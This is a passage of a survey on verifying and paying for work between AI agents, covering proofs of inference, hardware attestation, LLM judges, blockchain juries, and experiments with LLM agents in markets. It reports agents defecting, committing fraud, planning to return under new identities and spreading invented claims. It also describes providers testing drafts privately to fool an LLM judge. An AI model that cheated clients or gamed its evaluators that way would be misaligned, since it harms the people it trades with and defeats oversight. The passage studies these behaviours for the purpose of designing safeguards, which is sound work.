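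Specialised proof systems can already handle much larger models. In November 2025, *DiFR* cited a general-purpose method that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A year later, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems needed about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. This was still roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower than simply running the model. At these speeds, proving a 1,000-token answer takes between 20 seconds and 15 minutes, and costs about 2 to 75 cents if the hardware costs $3 an hour.

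The figures in *Sable* (2026) for a 32-billion-parameter model imply about 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. Sable used a faster graphics processor than the older system it was compared with, and its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they may reveal something about the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs that hide the model's parameters, which commercial providers would probably require. An ordinary computer can check proofs from the published systems in milliseconds to seconds, but a smart contract charges a fee for every step, so the proofs may need further compression before they can be used to release a payment.

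Providers can also prove only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this on a small language model, with the computation divided into 47 chunks. Proving the first and last chunks and five random ones took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all 47. If only one of the other 45 chunks was wrong, the chance of catching it was 11 percent. That is weak protection against someone changing one answer, but a provider that swaps in a cheaper model would very likely be caught, because nearly every chunk would be wrong.

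Even lighter checks require the provider to commit to the model's internal values and then reveal a few of them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different internal values. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which also uses commitments, added less than 1 percent to the provider's running time on a 13-billion-parameter model.

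None of these proofs shows that the program is the model the provider advertises. If the model is public, outsiders can rebuild the program from its parameters and compare the two, as three did for the x402 design. The design's developer also found that one of the contracts checking the proofs came from an older version than the published one, an honest mistake that users could easily have missed. Outsiders can't rebuild a secret model, so they can only test how it behaves.

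### Attesting the computation with hardware

*A402* relies on processors with a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The client puts money into a payment channel, which a service called a vault manages. The vault and the provider's program both run in protected areas and check each other's attestation reports. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The vault sets aside the price and forwards the client's request.
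2. The provider's program does the job, picks a secret number *t* and encrypts the result with it. It also produces an unfinished signature on the payment, which only someone who knows *t* can complete.
3. The vault checks the unfinished signature and approves the payment on condition that the provider reveals *t*.
4. The provider reveals *t*. The vault credits the provider, decrypts the result and passes it to the client.

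If the vault stops responding, the provider can complete the signature and collect its money on the blockchain. Anyone with both versions of the signature can work out *t* from the difference, so the provider can't collect without revealing the key to the result. This technique, called an adaptor signature, replaces the hash lock, and the protected hardware replaces the zero-knowledge proof.

In tests, requests took 340 to 370 milliseconds on average, including 200 milliseconds for a simulated job. Opening and closing a channel cost $3.35 at the paper's prices, regardless of how many requests it carried. In another mode, the client makes one deposit with the vault, which can then open channels to many providers without a blockchain transaction for each. This mode costs $2.05 in total, and the public cannot see which providers the client uses.

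Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *A402* also excludes attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This is a serious omission, because the provider holds the machine and would profit from breaking it. A provider that extracted the hidden signing key could claim payment for any output without doing the work. The tests used no real language model, and a large one would probably also need a protected graphics processor.

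| | Repetition under a deposit | Cryptographic proof | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | A second run of every job checked | About 10 to 1,000 times the original run | Small per request, plus $2 to $3 in Ethereum fees |
| Delay | 24 to 48 hours before payment | Seconds to minutes | A fraction of a second |
| How it can fail | Nobody checks, or honest runs differ | The program isn't the advertised model, or the proof is late | Someone extracts a key from the chip |
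| Reach for language models | Any model that outsiders can run | Tens of billions of parameters | Models that fit on protected hardware |

For answers from a language model today, attestation is the practical choice when an answer costs cents and the client needs it at once. Proofs are becoming affordable for answers worth several dollars. Repetition suits large jobs that use public models and can tolerate a day's delay.

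### What a valid proof leaves open

Sorting a list is the ideal job for all these methods because a program can check everything the client wants, which is that the entries are in order and that none has been added, lost or changed. It doesn't matter who sorted the list or what software they used.

When a client pays for the output of a named model, a proof shows only that the provider used that model. If the model invents a price, the proof is still valid. The proof is useful if the client knows how reliable the model is. If the named model gets 95 percent of such questions right and a cheaper one gets 80 percent, the client can be sure that the provider didn't substitute the cheaper one. The agreement should also fix the exact instructions and the random numbers the model uses. Otherwise, the provider could run the model twenty times and return whichever answer best suited the provider.

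Nobody can write a program that checks whether a market report is useful, because that depends on whether its conclusions are true and on what the firm already knew. A client can test the report's length, whether its totals add up and whether it covers every restaurant in the file, but a provider that knows these checks can tailor a worthless report to pass them.

The program can check only part of the menu file. It can catch invented prices only because the agreement requires the provider to leave missing prices blank. If the client had asked the provider to find the missing prices, the program would need the restaurants' real prices to check them. It also can't reliably determine whether two entries with similar names refer to the same restaurant.

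Sampling can help with such a file. In Peter Todd's "paypub" protocol from 2014, which Bitcoin Core mentions, the buyer sees a random part of the data before paying, and the seller has to unlock the rest to collect the money. If 5 percent of the rows contain invented prices, a random sample of 60 rows will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, but someone still has to look up the 60 prices. Sampling doesn't work for a market report, because a few random paragraphs reveal little about whether its conclusions are right.

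## Judging work that no program can check

Someone has to read a market report to decide whether it deserves payment. That reader will sometimes be wrong, and may gain from giving a wrong answer. Suppose the Chicago client orders a short report on restaurant prices on the same terms as the cleaning job. The report is worth $15 to the client and costs the provider $6 to produce, and the $10 price stays in escrow until an evaluator decides.

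### How often the evaluator can be wrong

Let *a* be the share of good reports that the evaluator rejects, and *b* the share of worthless ones that it accepts. A provider that does the work expects to earn 10(1 − *a*) − 6. One that submits a worthless report at no cost expects 10*b*. Honest work pays at least as well if

(1 − *a* − *b*) × 10 ≥ 6,

so the two error rates can add up to at most 40 percent. An evaluator that is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction isn't accurate enough. Under it, an honest provider expects $1.50 and a cheat $2.50.

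Now suppose the provider also locks a deposit *D*, which it loses if the evaluator rejects the report. The honest provider expects 10(1 − *a*) − *aD* − 6 and the cheat expects 10*b* − (1 − *b*)*D*, so the condition becomes

(1 − *a* − *b*)(10 + *D*) ≥ 6.

A larger deposit makes this easier to satisfy, but honest providers also lose more when the evaluator rejects good work. They will accept the job only if 10(1 − *a*) − *aD* ≥ 6.

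With both error rates at 25 percent, the deposit must be between $2 and $6. Below $2, cheating is more profitable than honest work, and above $6, honest providers stay away. Even at $2, an honest provider expects to earn only $1, compared with $4 under a perfect evaluator.

A suitable deposit exists only if *a* ≤ 0.4(1 − *b*), so deposits can make up for a lenient evaluator much better than for a strict one. If an evaluator accepts 70 percent of worthless reports but rejects only 10 percent of good ones, a deposit between $20 and $30 works. No deposit works if the evaluator rejects more than 40 percent of good reports. If a new provider has no money to lock up, the client could raise the price to $12, which has the same effect on the first condition as a $2 deposit.

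### The client, or an agent it pays

The client knows best what it needs and charges nothing for judging, but it saves $10 by rejecting a good report.

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) tested a market in which twenty-five language-model agents hired each other for tasks such as editing documents and analysing data. The client had to pay half the agreed price and decided on the rest after inspecting the work, without seeing its true score. Clients underpaid for 14 percent of the adequate work. They easily recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16). Instructing the agents to be honest didn't consistently help. Trade still produced 1.58 times as much surplus per completed task as when agents did their own work.

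The guaranteed half protects the provider but weakens its reason to do the work. For the $10 report, only $5 depends on the verdict and the work costs $6, so the provider earns more by cheating even if the client never makes a mistake. The rule suits jobs that cost the provider well under half their price, or providers with a reputation to protect, as in *Diagon*.

A third agent acting as evaluator has no stake in the verdict unless someone bribes it. If a provider makes $10 from a worthless report but only $4 from a good one, it can offer up to $6 to have the worthless one approved. A client that wants to avoid paying for a good report can offer up to $10. Suppose the evaluator earns 50 cents per job and would lose all future business if caught. To have reason to refuse $6, it must expect at least 12 more jobs, or 120 if only one bribe in ten is discovered. A busy evaluator can easily expect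 that many, but it could also take many bribes at once before anyone notices.

Xiong and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace already in use, where the evaluator is optional and its fee comes out of the job's budget. Besides bribery and secret control by the provider, *SoK* warns that an attacker may fill the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or get its own evaluator assigned by submitting a transaction just ahead of the real one. A deposit from the evaluator helps only if someone else can decide that its verdict was wrong.

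### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a report in seconds, and proofs or protected hardware can show that the verdict came from the agreed model.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such verdicts are right by comparing 18 models' answers to 2,458 questions with human labels. Each question asked whether a research report or a record of programming work met one stated requirement. The paper's measure, balanced accuracy, equals 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, so the 40 percent limit corresponds to a score of 80 percent.

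On research reports, the best model scored 94.7, and 17 of the 18 models scored above 80. On programming work, the best model scored 89.4, and only eight scored above 80. Human annotators scored about 94.5 on the reports and about 90.5 on the programming work, so the best models were roughly as reliable as people.

These scores are for single requirements, and a job usually has several. Suppose a report has to meet ten, and the judge is wrong about each one 5.3 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the report must pass all ten, the judge will reject 42 percent of perfect reports, a rate too high for any deposit to fix. If eight passes are enough, the judge will reject only about 1 percent of perfect reports, but a provider can then choose to skip two requirements.

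Checking each requirement separately also costs more. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, reading an average research report in the study once costs about 4 cents. Reading an average programming record once costs about 25 cents, so ten separate checks of it would cost $2.50. Asking about several requirements at once is cheaper, but when each request covered four or five requirements, every model tested became less accurate on programming work, often by ten points or more.

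Other studies give similar results where the criteria are clear:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that had the official answers to legal questions rejected 15 percent of the correct responses and accepted about 3 percent of the incorrect ones. If it judged the $10 job this well, an honest provider would expect to earn $2.50 and a cheat about 32 cents.
- In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a model agreed with human reviewers on 93.3 percent of decisions about administrative tasks, exactly as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.
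- In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a newer model, GPT 5.6-Terra, agreed with people on 90.5 percent of 4,390 decisions about work done on a computer.

Less is known about judging taste or usefulness. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on subjective preference, because they needed labels that others could reproduce. *BenGER* (2026) studied German legal essays, which are closer to a market report. Human markers disagreed widely, and the model's marks fell within their range. But the model's marks for whether the result was correct correlated less with the human marks when another model had written the essay (0.62 instead of 0.76). That is a concern for a market where nearly all providers are language models.

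It isn't clear whether a panel of different models would do better. The three leading models that Peng and colleagues compared shared only 16 to 21 percent of their errors, which suggests they could correct each other. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three models never beat the most accurate single judge, and it repeated 73 of 84 mistakes that another model had made with high confidence. The comparison favoured the single judge, because the researchers chose it after seeing which judge was most accurate.

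### Submissions written to fool the judge

All these error rates come from work that was not written to deceive the judge, so *b* would probably be higher in a market. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes known biases that a provider could use. When models compare answers, the order affects the result, and they tend to prefer text they wrote or find familiar. A provider that knows which model will judge its report could have that model rewrite it. Li and colleagues' experiment with x402 listings suggests that wording can have a large effect, although it concerned choosing a service rather than judging finished work.

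If the judge is a public model with published instructions, the provider can also test worthless drafts privately and submit one that passes. If each draft has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, fourteen drafts give the provider a better than even chance of finding one that does. A judge that looks very accurate on ordinary work can therefore fail against a provider that keeps testing drafts.

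*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes basing payment on evidence from outside the provider's own report, such as hidden tests, later audits or a record of what the provider's software did. After the provider submits the market report, the evaluator could look up ten randomly chosen prices. Persuasive writing can't change those prices, but it could still influence the evaluator's verdict on whether the report's conclusions follow from them.

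### Juries with something to lose

A randomly drawn jury is harder to bribe in advance, but its members need a reason to read the report. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that jurors who receive a flat fee and don't care about the outcome can vote at random.

Kleros, a jury system that runs on blockchains, ties jurors' pay to their votes. People who want to serve deposit its token, PNK, and the system draws jurors from among them at random, with better odds for larger deposits. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those whose votes match the final ruling share the fees and part of the other jurors' deposits. The losing side can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one. Kleros says it had resolved more than 2,000 disputes by about the start of 2024.

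The process costs too much for a $10 report. Kleros' *KIP-48 Development Courts on xDai*, a proposal for disputes over freelance programming, set the fee at 30 xDai (about $30) per juror. Three jurors would cost $90 and could take about 12 days without an appeal. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) proposes a similar system for the Solana blockchain. In its worked example, three jurors settle a $2,000 dispute over freelance work in about four days for $15.

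Jurors don't have to be very accurate if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 70 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 78 percent of the time. Its two error rates add up to 43 percent, which is slightly too high for the $10 job without a deposit. A panel of seven is right 87 percent of the time, which is good enough. But if jurors are right less than half the time, larger panels do worse, and misleading evidence can lead them all to make the same mistake.

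In Schuh's example, each juror earns a fee of $5 and risks a deposit of 200 units, here taken as dollars. Bribing two of the three jurors would therefore cost at least $410, much less than the $2,000 in dispute. Appeals to panels of 7, 15 and 31 jurors provide the protection, because a briber that has to win a majority on all four panels must pay 30 jurors at least $6,150 in total. If the victim doesn't appeal, $410 is enough. An attacker can also promise to pay jurors only if they vote its way and lose. If they all believe the promise and vote that way, they win, and the attacker pays nothing.

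An attacker could also buy influence over the whole system. UMA decides disputed bets by letting all token holders vote in proportion to their holdings. In March 2025, someone with about 25 percent of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. If panels were selected at random instead, a person with a quarter of the deposits would control a three-member panel about 16 percent of the time and a seven-member panel about 7 percent of the time.

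### Whether jurors choose the true answer or the obvious one

Kleros relies on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. People who need to make the same choice without talking to each other tend to pick the option that stands out, which is called a focal point. In Kleros, the focal point is supposed to be the truth, because each juror expects the others to vote for it.

But a juror who wants to maximise its pay should vote for the answer it expects to win, even if it believes that answer is wrong. Suppose the provider leaves restaurants with fewer than ten prices out of the market report, as the agreement requires, and the report looks incomplete as a result. A juror who reads the agreement carefully knows that the provider deserves payment, but if it expects the other two jurors only to skim the report, it can expect to earn more by voting for a refund.

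In an exchange recounted in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, a critic named Tan argued that the focal point is likely to be the simplest answer rather than the most correct one. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) argues that disputes that reach a jury often have no natural focal point, because parties usually settle when the right answer is obvious. Where a focal point does exist, it may reflect a shared prejudice or a rule of thumb such as splitting the difference.

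Appeals are the best reply to this objection. A juror who expects a larger and more careful panel to correct the first one has a reason to vote for the truth. The blockchain company Nethermind explains that a juror who alone voted for the eventual ruling receives all the fees and lost deposits from that round. This reward matters only if an appeal is likely, and few people would appeal a $10 dispute.

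Kleros' own experience partly supports the objection. *KIP-87*, a proposal for a new Kleros court, reports that jurors in Kleros' busiest court of 2025 often reacted to votes already cast, which they could see while voting was still open. Earlier rulings also influenced appeals. The proposal would hide votes until everyone has voted. This prevents direct copying, but jurors can still all guess the same obvious answer. Agreement among jurors also doesn't show how often they are right, and *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted in 2020 that nobody had measured Kleros' error rate.

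Voters may lie when they have a stake in the result. In *Truth by Consensus*, Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024) showed 120 students one side of a coin and asked them to report it, with the majority's report counting as the truth. When most of a group could earn more from a false result, the truth won at most 25 percent of the time. Adding a small reward for agreeing with the majority made people lie more. Kleros' jurors normally have no stake in a dispute, so the result applies mainly to juries that someone has bribed or packed, where paying jurors to agree seems to make the problem worse.

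### What each judge costs and how it can fail

The parties could instead appoint a human expert. An expert can weigh reasons and check facts, and has a professional reputation to lose. But ten minutes at an assumed $60 an hour costs $10, more than the $9 of value the job creates. Formal arbitration is far slower, with a median case at the Dutch arbitration institute NAI taking 12 months.

| Who decides | Cost and delay | Bribery and collusion | Manipulated submissions |
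|---|---|---|---|
| The client | Free and quick | Gains $10 by rejecting good work | May miss invented facts |
| A paid agent | Perhaps 50 cents, seconds | Either side may bribe or secretly control it | Often has the same weaknesses as a language model |
| A language model on protected hardware | Cents to a few dollars, seconds | Hard to bribe, but someone chooses its instructions | The main danger |
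| Three drawn jurors | $15 to $90, 4 to 12 days | Two jurors are enough if nobody appeals | Misleading evidence can sway them all |
| A human expert | $10 or more, hours to months | One person to bribe, with a career at risk | Probably the hardest to fool |

For a $10 report, only the first three are cheap enough to use every time. The others become affordable if the parties use them only when they disagree.

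### Betting on the arbiter's verdict

In the paper that questioned Kleros' error rate, Nikolaj Schwartzbach also proposed a contract that uses an arbiter only in disputes. The client locks the $10 price and the provider delivers the report. If the client accepts it or doesn't respond in time, the provider gets the money. To object, the client must lock an additional wager. If the provider then gives up, the client gets everything back. Otherwise, the provider locks an equal wager and sends the case to the arbiter. The winner gets the price and recovers its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

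Suppose the arbiter is wrong a quarter of the time and each wager is $10. An honest provider that fights a false complaint gains $10 with probability 0.75 and loses $10 with probability 0.25. It expects to gain $5, so it fights. A provider that delivered nothing has the opposite odds and expects to lose $5, so it gives up. A client that received a good report expects to gain $5 if it accepts the report, and nothing if it complains and the provider fights. Both sides therefore do best by being honest, and nobody needs to call the arbiter.

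For a price *x* and an error rate γ (gamma), the wager λ (lambda) has to satisfy

*x*γ/(1 − γ) < λ < *x*(1 − γ)/γ.

The lower limit makes the wager large enough that a cheating provider gives up, and the upper limit keeps it small enough that an honest one fights. A wager can meet both limits only if the error rate γ is below one half. With a price of $10 and an error rate of 25 percent, the wager must be between $3.33 and $30. If the contract settles disputes by coin toss with $10 wagers, honesty is still an equilibrium, but a dispute no longer favours the honest side. A client with a good report expects to gain $5 whether it accepts the report or complains falsely, and a provider that delivered nothing expects $0 whether it gives up or fights.

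This tolerates more errors than having an evaluator judge every job. At error rates of 25 percent, the evaluator needed a deposit and left an honest provider with at most $1, while here the provider keeps its full $4. But the wager also has to cover the arbiter's fee. The $15 jury is affordable at a 25 percent error rate, but an honest provider would risk a wager large enough to cover a $90 jury only if that jury were wrong less than 10 percent of the time.

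The contract also assumes that both sides know roughly how often the arbiter errs and can afford the wager. A new provider without a spare $10 loses every dispute. A cheat who is good at arguing could get the arbiter to err in more than half of the cheat's cases. It could also bribe the arbiter with up to $20, the difference between winning and losing.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the client knows whether the report is good. In Schwartzbach's model, the buyer always knows whether the goods arrived, but a client that doesn't notice invented prices in a report won't object. If the client notices a worthless report with probability *d*, a cheat expects to earn 10(1 − *d*), so honest work earns at least as much only when *d* is 0.6 or more. The client could use a language model to look for problems and leave the verdict to the arbiter. The language model could miss up to 40 percent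 of worthless reports before cheating earned more than honest work, and the client could check its warnings before risking $10 on a complaint.

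## What language-model agents do when they can cheat

The calculations so far assume agents that care only about their own earnings and never miscalculate. Language models may not fit either assumption, so researchers have put them in games and simulated markets where they can gain by cheating.

### Four dilemmas and four remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They ran each combination of players, game and remedy three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

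In three of the games, every player has an incentive to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets none. In a public goods game, each one-point contribution gives half a point to each of three players. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player that named the higher one also pays $2 to the other.

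The fourth, a trust game, is closest to paying a stranger in advance. One player can invest, and the other can share the proceeds or keep them. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If one invests and the other keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. As with paying in advance, only the partner has a reason to cheat, but in this game both players choose at the same time.

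Without any remedy, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time. Tewolde and colleagues then added one remedy at a time:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three.
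- **Reputation:** Each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** The players propose and vote on a mediator with public rules. A player can let the mediator move for it, for example by cooperating if everyone has delegated and defecting otherwise.
- **Contracts:** The players propose and vote on payments that depend on their moves, such as a fine for defecting. The contract applies only if everyone accepts it.

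The results are scaled so that 0 is what everyone would earn if all defected and 1 is what everyone would earn if all cooperated. The last column shows the results for a simulated population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Remedy | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not measured |
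| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With a remedy in place, cooperation persisted despite the switching because the models that cooperated with each other also earned the most. Mediation initially did worse than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when delegating was in their interest.

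The poor result for reputation is a problem for strangers, who can't rely on meeting again. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Friedman and Resnick's remedy for easily replaced names requires the opposite behavior, treating newcomers worse than proven partners. The difference in cooperation may partly reflect timing, since players lack a record mainly in the opening round.

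Under repetition, varying the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 had little effect on cooperation. This matches theory, because cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma is worthwhile whenever that chance is at least 0.5. But under reputation, agents cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower, which theory doesn't explain.

### A market that hostile agents join

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market in which agents can choose whom to deal with, unlike the players in *CoopEval*. Eighteen agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent can make only one of the goods. It loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumes. An agent that makes two units, swaps them for one of each other good and consumes both therefore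 gains a net 4. A fifth of any stock spoils each round, which makes hoarding unprofitable.

The agents swap goods without using money. When one agent proposes a swap, the other can accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing. The proposer therefore takes the same risk as a client that pays first. Each agent can trade only with seven to nine neighbours, remembers how they have behaved, and can send private messages or public warnings. Each agent is told that it has "no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate".

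Ng and Shen compared messages alone with seven added mechanisms. In each condition, four hostile agents joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing them to 47 percent of the market. The hostile agents were simple programs that always cheated. The table shows the average utility of an honest agent in each round, summed over the rounds.

| Condition | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 |
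|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out trades that agents delegate to it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents drop neighbours that cheat and ask for new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents that behave badly | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents rely on memory and warnings | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign terms, with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
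| Global reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents that had only messages and memory to rely on did fairly well. Even when nearly half the agents in the market were hostile, honest agents earned only 11 percent less per round than at the start. But the agents met the same few neighbours repeatedly, so they were more like regular business partners than like the Chicago and Lisbon agents.

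Mediation ranked first because it prevents cheating instead of punishing it. If both sides delegate a trade, the mediator swaps the goods and neither side can hold anything back. Delegating takes a single action, and an agent that doesn't plan to cheat gives up nothing by doing it. Agents delegated 58 percent of trades, and Ng and Shen report no defections in the rest. They suggest that having the mediator available deterred cheating, but agents may also have traded directly only with neighbours they already trusted. Agents made fewer trades with mediation (8,330) than with messages alone (12,563), so mediation's advantage didn't come from more trade.

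The punishment schemes did worst because victims had to pay to use them. An agent that punishes a cheat bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits, so selfish agents leave the punishing to others.

Contracts failed for several reasons. The agents drew up 4,817, but the other side rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, one party broke 708, or 21 percent. Agents made only 2,717 trades in this condition, less than a quarter as many as with messages alone. Each contract took several steps, and the other side could refuse at each one. Honest agents gained little from contracts because they would have delivered anyway.

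The penalty may also have been too low for larger deals. A party that breaks a contract keeps goods it could swap for others worth up to 3 per unit, so a penalty of 6 covers the gain on one or two units but might not on three or more. Unlike the mediator, a penalty also lets a party that has a reason not to deliver decide whether to deliver.

Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with hostile agents that also ran on DeepSeek-V3, revising the attackers' instructions after each attempt until they had six versions. The first version raised honest agents' utility by 14 percent, apparently because the attackers gave them more partners to trade with. The sixth did the most damage, cutting utility by 13.3 percent, from 1,556 to 1,350. Its attackers sent 1,099 private messages that mentioned a real trade and added an invented motive, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone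 else. Honest agents could check the trade but not the motive. The attackers also made 766 tempting proposals to waste the honest agents' time and goods. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 percent. Agents that still trusted each other could nevertheless keep using the mediator safely.

That mediator is part of the simulation's program. It works like an escrow evaluator that never makes a mistake, takes a bribe, charges a fee or goes offline, and it also controls the delivery, so it can move both goods at once. Two real strangers face the payment dilemma because they have no such mediator. The experiment therefore measures how much a perfect third party is worth to selfish agents, not whether they could find or build one.

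Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so nobody knows how much the totals would vary by chance. Mediation's 29 percent lead over messages alone is large, but the 7 percent gap between messages and contracts could easily be luck.

### When clients can't judge the work

Every agent in that market could see whether it had received its goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), the client, like a car owner at a garage, can't tell whether the provider did the right job for the right price.

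Four providers compete for four clients, all running GPT-5.1. Each client is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the provider finds out which. A cheap treatment costs the provider 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 to the client, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. A provider can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging the high price for the cheap treatment.

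Erlei and Meub varied one line of the providers' instructions, which told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise both sides' combined payoff, or gave them no goal. In 50 one-off markets per condition, providers with a selfish goal or no goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Clients hired none of them, so the market collapsed, as the theory of the payment dilemma suggests. Providers told to maximise the combined payoff planned almost no fraud and attracted nearly every client, but they charged so little that they lost money.

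A rule that made providers liable for solving the problem brought every client into the market. Selfish providers still overcharged, but this only moved money from clients to providers. The simulation enforces the rule perfectly, an advantage that Ng and Shen's mediator also has.

Clients paid attention to prices and missed the incentives behind them. In one set of markets, providers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Providers with no stated goal asked 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, so they earned 2 on the first and only 1 on the second. A client should have expected the cheap treatment every time, which is worth 1 on average after paying, less than the 1.6 for staying out. All the clients hired them anyway. Selfish providers asked 5 and 9, which gave them the same profit on either treatment and no reason to choose the wrong one, yet nobody hired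 them. (They mostly planned to cheat even so, which means the clients avoided a loss for the wrong reason.)

In markets that lasted 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down, and from the fourth round almost all clients hired even selfish providers. Those providers went on cheating nearly every time. Letting clients recognise providers from earlier rounds had opposite effects depending on the instructions:

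| Providers' goal | Clients' total income, providers not recognisable | Clients' total income, providers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $160 | $55 |
| None stated | $103 | $184 |

The clients would have earned $102 by staying out. When selfish providers were recognisable, the clients kept paying them for bad work and lost almost half of that. Recognition helps only if clients use it to avoid cheats. These clients also could judge providers only from their own experience, because the simulation had no public ratings.

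*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied an easier case, in which buyers discover the true quality after paying. The sellers and buyers were GPT-4o agents, and the researchers ran each condition five times. A seller earns $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one if it represents them honestly, but $6 on a low-quality product sold as high-quality. The deceived buyer loses $4.

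In one version of the market, buyers relied on public ratings alone. In the other, a seller could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit if the claim was false. A seller who cheats and is challenged with probability *c* expects to earn 6 − 8*c* dollars, so honest sellers earn at least as much as cheats if buyers challenge a quarter of false claims.

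Adding deposits reduced the average number of fraudulent sales per run from 45.8 to 14.0, although total sales rose from 357 to 462. The fraudulent share fell from about 13 percent to 3 percent. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. As in the earlier calculations, a deposit helped both sides by letting buyers trust more offers. But challenges in this market always produce the right verdict, so the result doesn't apply to work whose quality is open to dispute.

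Before the sellers acted, Lei and colleagues also asked them about their plans. With ratings alone, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings no longer matter, and 63 percent of answers showed an intention to return under a new identity. A model may not carry out a plan it describes, so the sales figures are better evidence of how the sellers behave.

Financial pressure had a less clear effect. The researchers sent sellers messages about higher fees, a price war or debts. With deposits, fraudulent sales fell to zero or one per run when the messages were about fees or debts, but reached eight in a price war, about as many as with ratings alone. Markets with ratings alone had 7 to 10 fraudulent sales under pressure, compared with 45.8 without it. Sellers in the pressure tests could also talk to each other, which may explain the drop.

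### Careless sellers and dishonest ones

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a more realistic market. A hundred agents buy and sell second-hand goods taken from eBay listings, and rely on ratings to decide whom to trust. The researchers first ran three of these markets for 30 simulated days. They then put one of five models in control of 20 agents in each market and continued for a week under different instructions, for a total of 45 runs.

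The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully. A second set added deadlines, such as three sales within five days. A third set told agents to take money from others, such as by selling things they didn't have. The table shows the share of sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or worse than described.

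| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, the failures look more like carelessness than fraud. The five models tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times, compared with 1,056 when told to cheat. But all five sometimes promised one item to several buyers. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the seller had to keep track. Reserving the item automatically would prevent this mistake better than a penalty would.

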